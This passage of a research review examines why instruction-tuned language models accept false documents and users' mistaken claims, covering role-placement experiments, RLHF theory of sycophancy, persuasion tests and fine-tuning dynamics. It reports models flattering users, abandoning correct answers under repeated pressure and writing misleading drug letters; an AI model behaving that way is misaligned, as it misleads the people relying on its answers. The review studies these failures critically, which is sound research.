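| Llama-3-8B, base | 46.9 | 66.4 | 52.3 | −14.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, tuned | 67.1 | 47.0 | 77.3 | +30.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 44.7 | 65.9 | 52.7 | −13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 88.2 | 88.2 | 92.4 | +4.2 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 42.8 | 62.4 | 54.6 | −7.8 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 54.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | +1.4 |
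| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 73.3 | 78.7 | 68.6 | −10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 79.2 | 86.0 | 84.6 | −1.4 |
| GPT-4o, tuned | 48.1 | 27.6 | 55.6 | +28.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, tuned | 74.2 | 69.7 | 81.7 | +12.0 |

All four base models accepted the false paragraph most often when it appeared in the assistant's turn. After tuning, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral accepted it most often in the user's turn, while Qwen2.5 still accepted it most often in the assistant's. The same switch, with the same exception, appeared on BoolQ and TruthfulQA. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also accepted it more often in the user's turn than in the assistant's, but OpenAI has not released base versions for comparison. Han and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning directly causes the high susceptibility to falsehoods from the user.

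### How far tuning moved each model

A difference of 1.4 points is weak grounds for calling one model typical and another an exception. The tuned Mistral and Qwen2.5 models each knew the answers to about 293 of the Natural Questions items, so Mistral's 1.4-point lead for the user's turn and Qwen's 1.4-point lead for the assistant's turn each amount to four questions. The paper also gives GPT-4o mini's results twice, apparently from separate runs, and the two sets differ by up to 1.5 points.

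Qwen clearly favoured the assistant's turn only on TruthfulQA, by about 28 of 390 questions. On Natural Questions with the credibility paragraphs, it favoured the user's turn, by 90.8% to 87.0%.

The change in the gap from base to tuned model is more informative. On Natural Questions, the user-minus-assistant gap rose by about 44 points in Llama-3, 17 in Llama-3.1, 9 in Mistral and 9 in Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5's gap rose about as much as Mistral's but stayed negative because its base version started further below zero.

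The gap also moved towards the user on the other question sets and with the other styles of persuasion. It did so in all 36 comparisons (four models, three question sets and three styles), by between 2.5 and 57.4 points. The comparisons are not independent, since they reuse the same models and questions, and Meta made two of the four models. Even so, their consistency is much stronger evidence than the rankings that the tuned models respond differently to roles.

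In three of the four models, the main change was that the tuned version accepted more misinformation from both roles. Acceptance from the assistant's turn rose by 22 points in Llama-3.1, 21 in Mistral and 7 in Qwen2.5. Han and colleagues call the change a "shift", which suggests that the user's turn gained influence at the assistant's expense. Only Llama-3 fits that description, as its acceptance from the assistant's turn fell from 66.4% to 47.0%. The average of the two layouts rose by only 3 points in Llama-3, compared with 31 in Llama-3.1, 25 in Mistral and 12 in Qwen2.5. A special trust in the user can explain why the user's turn gained more, but not why the assistant's turn also gained in those three models.

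Some of the overall rise may come from the choice of questions, since a base model and its tuned version correctly answer different questions. The gap is less affected because each version gets the same questions in both layouts.

The shift towards the user remains when acceptance is measured in odds, which have no upper limit, so the rates nearing 100% do not fully explain why the gap shrank. In base Qwen2.5, the odds of acceptance from the user's turn were 0.59 times the odds from the assistant's turn, and after tuning they were 0.89 times. In Mistral, the ratio rose from 0.72 to 1.11.

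### When the question and the document share a message

The single-turn results are a problem for the role explanation. The single-turn layout also puts the false paragraph in the user's message, so it should produce more acceptance than the assistant-turn layout if the user's role gives the paragraph its influence. On Natural Questions, tuned Llama-3 and the two GPT models did accept the paragraph more often in the single-turn layout. Llama-3.1 accepted it equally often in both layouts. Qwen2.5 and Mistral accepted it more often in the assistant-turn layout, with Mistral accepting it 82.9% of the time there and 54.6% in the single-turn layout.

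Han and colleagues reply that a separate turn makes the user's document more prominent. All six tuned models accepted more misinformation in the user-turn layout than in the single-turn layout, on every question set. But three of the four base models also showed this pattern, with differences of 5 to 12 points on Natural Questions, so giving the document its own turn had an effect before any tuning.

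Mistral's figures are also harder to interpret because the researchers' prompt for this model has no system turn, so the instruction to answer "based on the document" goes in a user message. In the single-turn layout the instruction comes before everything else, but in the other two it comes after the document, just before the model answers. This change in position may account for some of the 30-point difference between Mistral's single-turn and user-turn results. It does not affect the comparison between the assistant's turn and the separate user turn, since the instruction has the same position in both.

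The single-turn layout is probably the closest to normal use, since people commonly paste a document and a question into one message. The experiment gives less support in that layout to the idea that the user's role is decisive.

### Role labels for models without roles

The base models received improvised plain-text labels, such as "User" and "Assistant", which they had no special training to recognise, while the tuned models received their developers' own templates. The two versions therefore differed in both weights and format, and either could have affected the gap between them.

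Han and colleagues suggest that base models learn during pre-training to pay more attention to the assistant's role. A simpler explanation is that base models continue text, and the prompt looks like a transcript. People in a transcript usually don't contradict themselves from one line to the next. If the speaker labelled "Assistant" has just argued for Virginia, "Virginia" is a likely continuation when that speaker's next line begins. Base models would then favour the assistant's turn even if they hadn't learned to trust assistants.

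Running the tuned models with the plain-text labels as well could separate the two changes. If the models still favoured the user, the official markers could not be the cause. Pandere and colleagues gave base and tuned models identical prompts, but those prompts had no chat roles, so their experiment cannot test this claim.

The assistant-turn layout may also suggest to a human reader that the user doubts the document. The user asks a question, the assistant replies with the document, and the user then asks, "What is the correct answer?" If a model trained on conversations had learned to draw the same inference, it would discount the document for that reason, regardless of what it had learned about trusting users. The user-turn layout doesn't suggest doubt, although three user messages without a reply are also unusual in a chat.

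Results with other styles of persuasion suggest that the fit between speaker and text may matter too. On Natural Questions, tuned Llama-3.1 accepted the logical paragraphs 88.2% of the time from the assistant's turn and 92.4% from the user's. For the credibility paragraphs, the rates were 75.2% and 93.9%. A person could plausibly claim to have spent a lifetime studying ancient languages, but the same claim is absurd from an AI assistant. However, the emotional paragraphs, which rely on feeling more than credentials, produced a nearly identical gap (74.8% and 92.4%), so this mismatch cannot be the whole explanation.

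Han and colleagues prefer the explanation that tuned models pay more attention to the user's turn, but they did not measure attention inside any model. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* links the chat template to weaker use of the user's text, which is hard to reconcile with a general increase in attention to the user. The four open models are also small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their developers have not disclosed enough about the tuning data to show why Llama-3 changed so much more than Qwen2.5.

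### Longer misinformation

Each Farm message has three paragraphs, and Han and colleagues repeated their test with two and then all three. In most models, the gap between how much misinformation they accepted from the user's turn and from the assistant's turn shrank as the text got longer. Llama-3's gap on Natural Questions fell from 30.3 points to 21.4 and then 16.8. GPT-4o mini's fell from 11.3 to 2.3, and Llama-3.1's from 4.2 to 1.2. On BoolQ, with all three paragraphs, Llama-3.1 accepted slightly more from the assistant's turn. The researchers interpret this as a return towards the base models' pattern but do not establish the cause.

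GPT-4o and Mistral did not follow the trend. GPT-4o's gap narrowed on Natural Questions, from 28.0 to 20.6 points, but widened on BoolQ (from 16.2 to 21.8) and TruthfulQA (from 6.1 to 10.6). Mistral's gap went up and down, staying within about 4 points of zero.

Longer texts did not consistently raise acceptance either. In Llama-3 on Natural Questions, acceptance from the user's turn fell from 77.3% to 68.8%, while acceptance from the assistant's turn rose from 47.0% to 52.0%. Extra paragraphs can weaken a false argument, as the third paragraph about Virginia does when it gives the two dates that refute it. This could explain the fall in the user's turn but not the rise in the assistant's. The researchers report results for longer texts only for tuned models, so it is unclear whether length undoes an effect of tuning or narrows the gap between the two turns for some other reason.

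### Later tests of who is speaking

The closest later test of message roles used a newer model and an artificial task. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of an invented item, and the model could name one of three codes or abstain. Bronder ran the test twice, four days apart. When an earlier assistant turn gave a false code, the model adopted it in none of the 22 usable trials in the first run and none of the 24 in the second. When a tool result gave the false code, the model adopted it in 14 of 24 trials in the first run and 7 of 24 in the second. Anthropic's format places tool results inside user messages, so this difference fits the idea that tuned models give less weight to the assistant's turn.

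The instructions may be another reason, however, because they told the model to retrieve a particular record, and the assistant's remark was not that record. The model abstained in every usable trial with the assistant's remark, even when the remark contained the correct code. In a further study, the user announced two records in advance, one of them ordinary text in the final user message. Claude Opus 5 adopted a false code from the ordinary text in 60 of 60 trials and from the tool result in 57 of 60. Whether the user had identified the text as a source may have mattered more than the kind of message it appeared in. The items were also invented, so the model had no knowledge to abandon. Bronder's results therefore bear on which text a model treats as a source, and are only indirect evidence of why it gives up a known fact.

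Other experiments show that a model's own words can considerably influence its answers. In Jeripity Venkata's test, most models resisted a false sentence better after stating their own answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model tended to stick with an earlier answer that it could see, but this bias disappeared when the researchers told it that another model had given the answer. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested the opposite case by giving models a counterargument to their current answer. Seven models changed their answers more often, by 7.1 points on average, when the prompt described the counterargument as their own earlier output than when it was anonymous.

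*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found a similar order on moral questions. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 followed a view attributed to themselves more than one attributed to the user, and the user's view more than another AI's. Many of these experiments identify the speaker in words, whereas Han and colleagues changed only the role markers. Their low assistant-turn figures for Llama-3 and GPT-4o therefore should not be taken as evidence that these models generally distrust their own statements.

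Other sources can sway instruction-tuned models more than the user does, which is evidence against the view that tuning teaches models to trust the user above all. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly, adding a claim in favour of a plausible wrong option. The claim changed the models' answers far more often when it was attributed to an expert, a reference work or another credible source than when it was attributed to the user. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong options, models that changed their answers sided with the source more often than with the user.

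They also compared the effect of a lookup tool's result with that of a user's report that the tool had returned the same answer. The report influenced most models nearly as much as the real result, so the apparent quality of the evidence mattered more than whether it came from the tool or the user.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found a similar order with trivia questions and free-form answers. A one-line note saying that a "verified source" gave a wrong answer overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models. In most of them, the note had more effect than a user who claimed to be an expert. OLMo-2 responded about equally to both, and Gemini-3.1-Pro showed no increase in wrong answers with either. By altering the internal activity of three open models, Kumar and Chopra could also reduce deference to either the source or the user with a much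 smaller effect on deference to the other. This separation would not be expected if both kinds of deference came from a single learned tendency to trust the user.

These findings are compatible with the role results if models distinguish text in the user's turn from the user's own opinion. Han and colleagues labelled their false paragraph "Document" in every layout, so the user appeared to supply the text without vouching for it. A tuned model may draw on the user's turn for its answer and still give the user's opinion less weight than an expert's. This narrower claim fits the evidence better than the claim that tuned models trust the user.

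Shapira and colleagues found that an unsupported claim persuaded models more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. To test whether the models were trying to please the user, the researchers told them in one condition that only an independent grader would see the answer. The user's false claim then had about as much effect as it did when the answer was meant for the user.

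## The view that preference training rewards agreement

An assistant could learn to agree with users without learning that users are reliable. Suppose a user writes, "I think Virginia was the first state", and a rater compares two replies. One agrees and compliments the user's knowledge of history, and the other says it was Delaware. Many raters would choose the correction, but some would prefer the friendlier reply or share the user's mistake. A reward model trained to predict their choices would give some credit for agreement, and training the assistant to earn higher scores from that model would make it agree more often.

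On this view, preference training rewards a model for agreeing with the user, whether or not the user's statement is good evidence. The idea comes from research on sycophancy, which has mostly studied users' opinions and suggestions rather than documents.

### Early tests of sycophancy

The first large tests gave mixed evidence about preference training. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) told models a user's opinion on a subject such as politics or philosophy, then asked for the model's view. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that large base models in these tests already agreed with the user, and that RLHF neither increased this tendency nor removed it. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy, while later instruction-tuned models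 clearly agreed with the user.

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM models, with up to 540 billion parameters, and their instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM. On questions without a correct answer, agreement with the user increased with both model size and instruction tuning. Sycophantic models also endorsed plainly wrong sums when the user did, even though they could identify the sums as wrong. Google made Flan-PaLM by supervised fine-tuning alone, so preference training cannot explain the increase from PaLM to Flan-PaLM.

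In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five released assistants (two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) on more realistic requests. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument when the user said they liked it or had written it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants sometimes switched to a wrong one, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the most affected and GPT-4 the least.

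Of the tests Sharma and colleagues ran, the one on poetry most resembles accepting false context. They chose 15 famous poems that each assistant could attribute correctly, then wrote 300 requests that asked for an analysis of a poem but named the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error. One could attribute "Song" to John Donne but attributed it to Sylvia Plath when the user did. All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, but the tests included no versions without that training, so they can't show whether it caused the errors.

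### What raters prefer

Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences collected by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature affected the rater's choice. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, about as well as a preference model with 52 billion parameters.

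Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that most affected which reply raters chose, though it was not always the strongest. Any single feature changed the probability that raters chose a reply by at most about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Raters also favoured truthful replies, so preference training rewards accuracy as well as agreement, and the two can compete.

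Users are often right, so agreement is often appropriate. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge each user's claim and score how strongly each reply endorsed it. They applied this method to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena contains votes by people who compare two models' replies to their own prompts, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries.

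| Dataset | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More minus less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Raters slightly favoured agreement in all three datasets, often where the user was right. For valid factual claims, the preference for agreement was about 14 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 4 in Community Alignment. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

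Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that raters generally prefer flattery. That conclusion is limited because, as they note, a reward model trained on many valid claims may learn that agreement is good in general and reward agreement with false claims too. Training can also turn a weak preference into a strong tendency.

### How training strengthens a preference

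Preference training usually aims for high reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. In the standard formulation, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's distribution of replies departs from the original one. The number β sets the cost of departing. The exact solution is

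π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β),

where π₀(y | x) is the starting probability of reply y to prompt x, π(y | x) is its probability after training, and r is its reward. A reply therefore gains probability if its reward is high compared with the rewards of the other replies, and a smaller β makes the change larger.

Suppose a model has two possible replies to the user who believes in Virginia. It endorses the falsehood with probability 0.4 and corrects it with probability 0.6. The reward model gives 1.0 for endorsing and 0.5 for correcting, and β is 0.5. The unnormalised weights are

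- endorse: 0.4 × exp(1.0 / 0.5) = 0.4 × 7.39 = 2.96
- correct: 0.6 × exp(0.5 / 0.5) = 0.6 × 2.72 = 1.63

and the new probability of endorsement is 2.96 ÷ (2.96 + 1.63), or about 0.64. The model now endorses the falsehood more often than it corrects it, although it has learned nothing new about the states. The table shows how the result changes with other invented values.

| Starting probability of endorsement | Reward for endorsing minus correcting | β | Probability after training |
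|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | +0.5 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| 0.40 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.40 | +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 0.40 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | +0.5 | 0.1 | 0.60 |

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) develop this reasoning into a general theory in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. (Their β is the inverse of the β used here.) Some possible replies to a prompt endorse the user's false belief, and others correct it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the endorsing replies and m₀ the average over the correcting ones, both weighted by the starting model's probabilities. Training makes endorsement more likely if and only if m₁ is greater than m₀.

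When training pressure is weak, this condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards. Under stronger pressure, a few replies with very high scores can reverse the result. For example, if every endorsing reply earns 1, while 95% of correcting replies earn 0 and the other 5% earn 3, correcting earns only 0.15 on average. Endorsement then becomes more common when β is 1. At β = 0.5, where the pressure is stronger, the few high-scoring corrections outweigh that low average and endorsement becomes less common.

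Shapira and colleagues also point out that training has little to amplify when the starting model almost never endorses the falsehood. The fifth row of the table is an example, but the sixth shows that firm knowledge protects less under strong pressure.

The rewards themselves come from comparisons. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

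so the reward difference of 0.5 in the example would arise if raters chose the endorsing reply 62% of the time. With many replies, the average log-odds of these choices determine which kind earns more on average. A simple majority for endorsement isn't enough. Suppose nine in ten endorsing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer endorsement in 54% of comparisons overall, but its average reward is slightly lower.

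Even a small preference for agreement in the training data may have a large effect on the model. In HH-RLHF, when two replies differed in how agreeable they were, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. If a reward model attributed that whole difference to agreement, the more agreeable reply would receive a reward about 0.35 higher. With β at 0.1, training would then raise a 40% chance of endorsing a claim to about 96%. This estimate is at the upper end, because raters also reward truth and many of the claims were valid.

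The theory assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can fit any pattern of preferences, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real training only approximates these conditions. Shapira and colleagues prove that the result still holds with some error in the reward model if the raters' bias is large enough.

They suggest that the bias may arise because raters value support for its own sake or because they share the user's false belief. A shared belief would matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, and they conjecture that such data produce more sycophantic models. The large difference for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users judge replies to their own prompts, fits that conjecture, but the three collections differ in many other ways.

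### Experiments on the reward

Shapira and colleagues then checked how often actual reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests, each accompanied by either a user's hesitant suggestion or an "Are you sure?" challenge. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the replies.

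The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Correcting replies scored higher on most prompts, so the reward models cannot have learned that agreement is always better. The measurement is also imprecise, because the two instructions produced different styles and the researchers did not control for length or warmth. One sample prompt asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so it contains no false belief to correct.

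In a second test, a model trained with supervised fine-tuning wrote several replies to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, agreement rose on prompts where the reward model favoured it and fell on the others. This partly follows from the design, since the researchers used the same reward model to sort the prompts and select the replies. They also compared the supervised model with a version trained with reinforcement learning, which agreed with users more often. That comparison is closer to real training but covers only one pair of models.

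Sharma and colleagues also found mixed results when they optimised replies against the preference model used to train Claude 2, with some forms of sycophancy increasing and others decreasing. They then used the same preference model to score replies after giving it a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. Selecting replies by these new scores produced more truthful answers, so the ordinary scores had sometimes favoured less truthful ones.

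Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed the reward directly in an experiment. Some developers now replace human raters with a language model that judges replies using a written rubric. The researchers selected 20 values they considered likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had Claude Opus write rubrics for them. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

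Llama 3.2 3B was trained for 1,000 steps under each rubric, and under an opposite rubric for each value. On average, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the rubric emphasised the value, 36.9% when it emphasised the opposite, and 37.9% under a neutral judge. In all 20 pairs, the rate was higher under the rubric that emphasised the value. The experiment shows that the criteria for reward can cause sycophancy, but the increase over the neutral judge was only 2 percentage points, even though the values were chosen to produce sycophancy.

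OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that training had put too much weight on short-term preference signals.

Their proposed correction is to subtract a penalty from the reward when a reply endorses a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps endorsement at its starting level is

λ = max(0, β × log(m₁ / m₀)).

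In the worked example, setting λ to 0.5 gives both replies a score of 0.5, so the probability of endorsement stays at 0.4. The penalty stops training from amplifying the starting model's tendency to endorse the false belief, but it does not remove that tendency. Developers also need a way to detect agreement and to know that the belief is false, because penalising all agreement would discourage the model from accepting true corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes ordinary training as little as possible, but they have not trained a model with it. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar agreement score when selecting replies.

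### Persuasion and compliance

A model may agree with a user in its reply but still give the right answer when asked the question again. Xu and colleagues distinguished the two behaviours in their persuasion experiment with the Farm questions. After each of the user's turns, they asked the model the original multiple-choice question, then deleted that exchange from the conversation. They stopped when the model's answer changed.

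The plain false statement in the first turn overturned between 4.1% and 63.4% of correct answers, depending on the model. By the end of the conversations, the figure was 20.7% for GPT-4, 47.9% for Vicuna-13B, 50.1% for ChatGPT, 63.7% for Vicuna-7B and 78.2% for Llama-2-7B-chat. When the user only repeated the falsehood, the share of ChatGPT's and GPT-4's correct answers that had been overturned was 1.4 to 2 times as high by the fourth turn as after the first. Repetition adds no evidence, so social pressure explains these further changes better than a reasonable response to new information does.

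Some of the changes may be random. GPT-4 answered only 95.4% of the questions correctly at the start of the experiment, although Xu and colleagues had chosen questions that it could answer. They checked each answer up to four times and stopped at the first error, so a random error at any check would count as persuasion.

In roughly a quarter to nearly half of the conversations, depending on the question set, ChatGPT agreed with the falsehood in a reply but still chose the right answer in the separate check. One would expect this if training rewarded agreeable replies without changing what the model treats as true. This report does not count such agreement as acceptance, because the model's answer stayed the same. However, Xu and colleagues observed that it often came before a change of answer.

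Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested whether models comply with requests that make no sense. For each of 50 drugs, they asked models to write a persuasive letter saying that the brand-name version had new side effects and that people should take the generic instead. The two names refer to the same drug, and earlier tests had shown that the models could match them almost perfectly. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. Llama 3 70B was the most resistant but refused only 21.

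Small changes to the prompt had large effects on some models. When Chen and colleagues told the models that they could refuse, GPT-4 refused 32 requests and GPT-4o refused 31, while the Llama models hardly changed. When the prompt also told the models to first recall the relation between the names, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused 47 requests and correctly explained why. Llama 3 70B refused 46 and GPT-4o mini refused 31. Llama 3 8B refused 33 but didn't give the right reason.

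Chen and colleagues attribute the compliance to training that puts helpfulness ahead of honesty. Their results fit that explanation but do not rule out others, because they did not test any model before preference training. The user also expressed no opinion and asked for a letter, not for the truth about the drugs, so a model could comply because it follows instructions, without any tendency to agree with people's beliefs. The letter would still mislead its readers, but it does not show that the model has changed its answer about whether the drugs are the same.

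### Measurements on newer models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement with claims about facts, morals, the user's abilities or work, and the nature of AI. The researchers counted a reply as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. The rate ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across the models. Modern assistants therefore do not all become strongly sycophantic, even though preference training is standard in their development.

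The researchers then added a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else had little effect, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement.

A user's profile is weak evidence of whether a factual claim is true, so this result suggests that models adapt to the person as well as to the evidence. But a matching profile may make claims about the user's own life or abilities more plausible. The profiles and messages were also synthetic, so these rates do not estimate how often the models agree inappropriately in ordinary use.

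### From a user's opinion to a document

Unlike in all these cases, nobody in the prompt says they believe the Jamestown paragraph. Preference training could reward agreement with people without explaining why a model accepts a document that nobody endorses.

Yao and colleagues compared how different kinds of claim affect models' answers to multiple-choice questions, using 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Before each question, they placed a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" or "A professor who specializes in this topic said the answer is B". They then measured, in log-odds, how much the sentence reduced the model's preference for its own answer over B. A control sentence, "One of the listed options is B", mentioned B without recommending it.

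The control sentence had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement, and between a third and three-quarters of the effect of a user insisting on B. Much of the influence therefore came from having an answer in the prompt, even with no person to please. Yao and colleagues also found that base models already responded to claims in the prompt, but that the tendency to abandon a stated answer when asked only "Are you sure?" appeared mainly after instruction tuning.

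Tuned models adopted the user's opinion much more often when it came after their own answer. They switched to B on 12% to 52% of the questions they knew when "I think the answer is B" came before the question, and on 61% to 100% when the user sent it after the model had answered. Jeripity Venkata found the opposite for a false sentence presented as coming from a new source. Models followed it less often once they had stated their own answer. The two studies used different models and questions, but the contrast suggests that a user's disagreement affects models differently from a contradicting source.

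Defenders of the sycophancy explanation can reply that a document in the user's turn may count as the user's claim. People often paste in text because they believe it, and Shapira and colleagues define a user's stance to include beliefs that the prompt only implies. Sharma and colleagues' poetry test gives this reply some support, since the user presented the false attribution as background without arguing for it. The reply also fits Han and colleagues' finding that tuning increased the influence of the user's turn relative to the assistant's.

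This view fits their other results less well, since tuned models also accepted the paragraph when it appeared in the assistant's turn, and base models accepted it without any preference training. In the experiments by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, a credible source had more influence than the user, and hiding the answer from the user made little difference. Both results would be surprising if models accepted documents mainly to agree with users.

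Preference training might still increase acceptance for reasons unrelated to pleasing the user. Shapira and colleagues' condition applies to any behaviour that earns a higher reward, and raters may prefer answers that stay close to a document in the prompt, especially if they do not check whether it is true. To test this, researchers could score two replies to the Jamestown prompt, one that follows the paragraph and one that corrects it, and repeat the comparison across many false documents. Shapira and colleagues' reward tests used only users' suggestions and challenges, so they did not measure this incentive.

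## The view that the training data sets the balance between prompt and memory

Goyal and colleagues explain context reliance by the mix of training examples, rather than by trust in the user or a reward for agreement. They illustrate the two kinds of example that matter with a statement that someone loved playing the violin, followed by a question about which instrument that person played. The model has to use the statement if the person is Emmy, about whom it has no stored facts, but if the person is Einstein, it can answer from memory and do just as well in training.

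Goyal and colleagues call examples like Emmy's context-critical, while examples like Einstein's are redundant because the document repeats what the model already knows. On this view, whether a tuned model accepts the Jamestown paragraph is a side effect of how many examples of each kind it saw and how long its training lasted.

### A rise and then a fall

Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned three base models, Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B, on the public instruction datasets TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca. They used only supervised fine-tuning, without preference training, and tested the models every 50 steps.

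One test used 500 biographies with swapped names, such as a life of Enrico Fermi in which he is born in Vinci in 1452 and paints the *Mona Lisa*. Another used 400 questions about invented events, with passages written by ChatGPT. In a third, which had no document, the model had to end a quotation beginning "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". A model relying on memory would write "fonder" instead.

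On TULU, Llama2-7B's rate of following the context rose from about 30% to 60% early in training, then fell to about 35%. On the invented events alone, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. The other models and datasets showed the same rise and fall. Average scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension kept improving long after the rate began to fall, so the models were not simply getting worse overall.

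The final 35% is far below the peak but slightly above the base model's level. When Goyal and colleagues write that context reliance decreases, they are comparing the finished model with an intermediate version that developers would not normally release.

The starting figure may also be too low, because a base model that has not yet learned to answer questions may give neither the context's answer nor the remembered one. Part of the early rise could come from the model learning to answer questions at all. This would not explain the later fall, since the models were still getting better at answering ordinary questions.

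The fall persisted when the researchers instructed the model to answer only from the context, and also when they updated all of its weights instead of training a small set of added ones.

Goyal and colleagues treat the fall as a failure, but some of their passages are plainly false, such as one saying that Iraq invaded Qatar in 1990. Others present news from after the model's training, such as an earthquake in 2030 that makes Afghanistan move its capital from Kabul to Herat. The test counts an answer from memory as a failure in both cases, so we can't tell from the rise or the fall whether the model became better at judging documents.

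### How redundant examples could pull a model back

Early in fine-tuning, a model has high loss on context-critical examples because it hasn't learned to use the context. These examples therefore have a large influence on how the weights change, and the model learns to draw on the context. Once it can answer them, their influence shrinks and the redundant examples matter more. If memory predicts the answers to those examples better than the context does, the model can lower its loss further by shifting back towards memory.

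Goyal and colleagues formalise this with a transformer that has a single layer. Its input is three tokens: a context c, a subject s and a relation r, such as [Bangkok, Thailand, capital]. The model scores the possible answers by

z = σ_c v(c) + σ_s v(s) + σ_r v(r).

The σ terms are attention weights, which add up to 1 and set how much each token contributes. Each v lists a token's support for every possible answer. The support that "Thailand" gives to "Bangkok" is the model's memory of the fact.

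At the start, the context and the subject each have an attention weight of one half, and the relation has none. Training changes only the attention weights. If the context and subject differ only in their support for the right answer, an example's pull towards the context is proportional to

σ_c σ_s × (support from context − support from memory) × (1 − p),

where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. The pull is positive when the context is the better guide and negative when memory is. It weakens as the model becomes more certain of the right answer.

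Suppose there are 100 possible answers, and the context adds 6 to the score of the right one. Memory adds nothing in a context-critical example and 15 in a redundant one. The table uses these invented numbers and leaves out the factor σ_c σ_s, which is the same for both examples.

| Attention to context | Context-critical: probability of right answer | Pull towards context | Redundant: probability of right answer | Pull towards memory |
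|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 17% | 4.99 | 99.7% | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 69% | 1.85 | 91% | 0.82 |
| 0.98 | 78% | 1.30 | 83% | 1.53 |

The redundant example has almost no influence at first because the model already answers it correctly. As attention moves to the context, the model's confidence in that answer falls, and at 0.98 the pull towards memory is stronger than the pull towards the context.

Goyal and colleagues prove a version of this view for training data with at least as many context-critical examples as redundant ones. For some learning rate, the first training step pushes attention towards the context and the second pushes it back towards the subject. When the context contradicts memory, the model favours the context's answer more after the first step than before training or after the second step.

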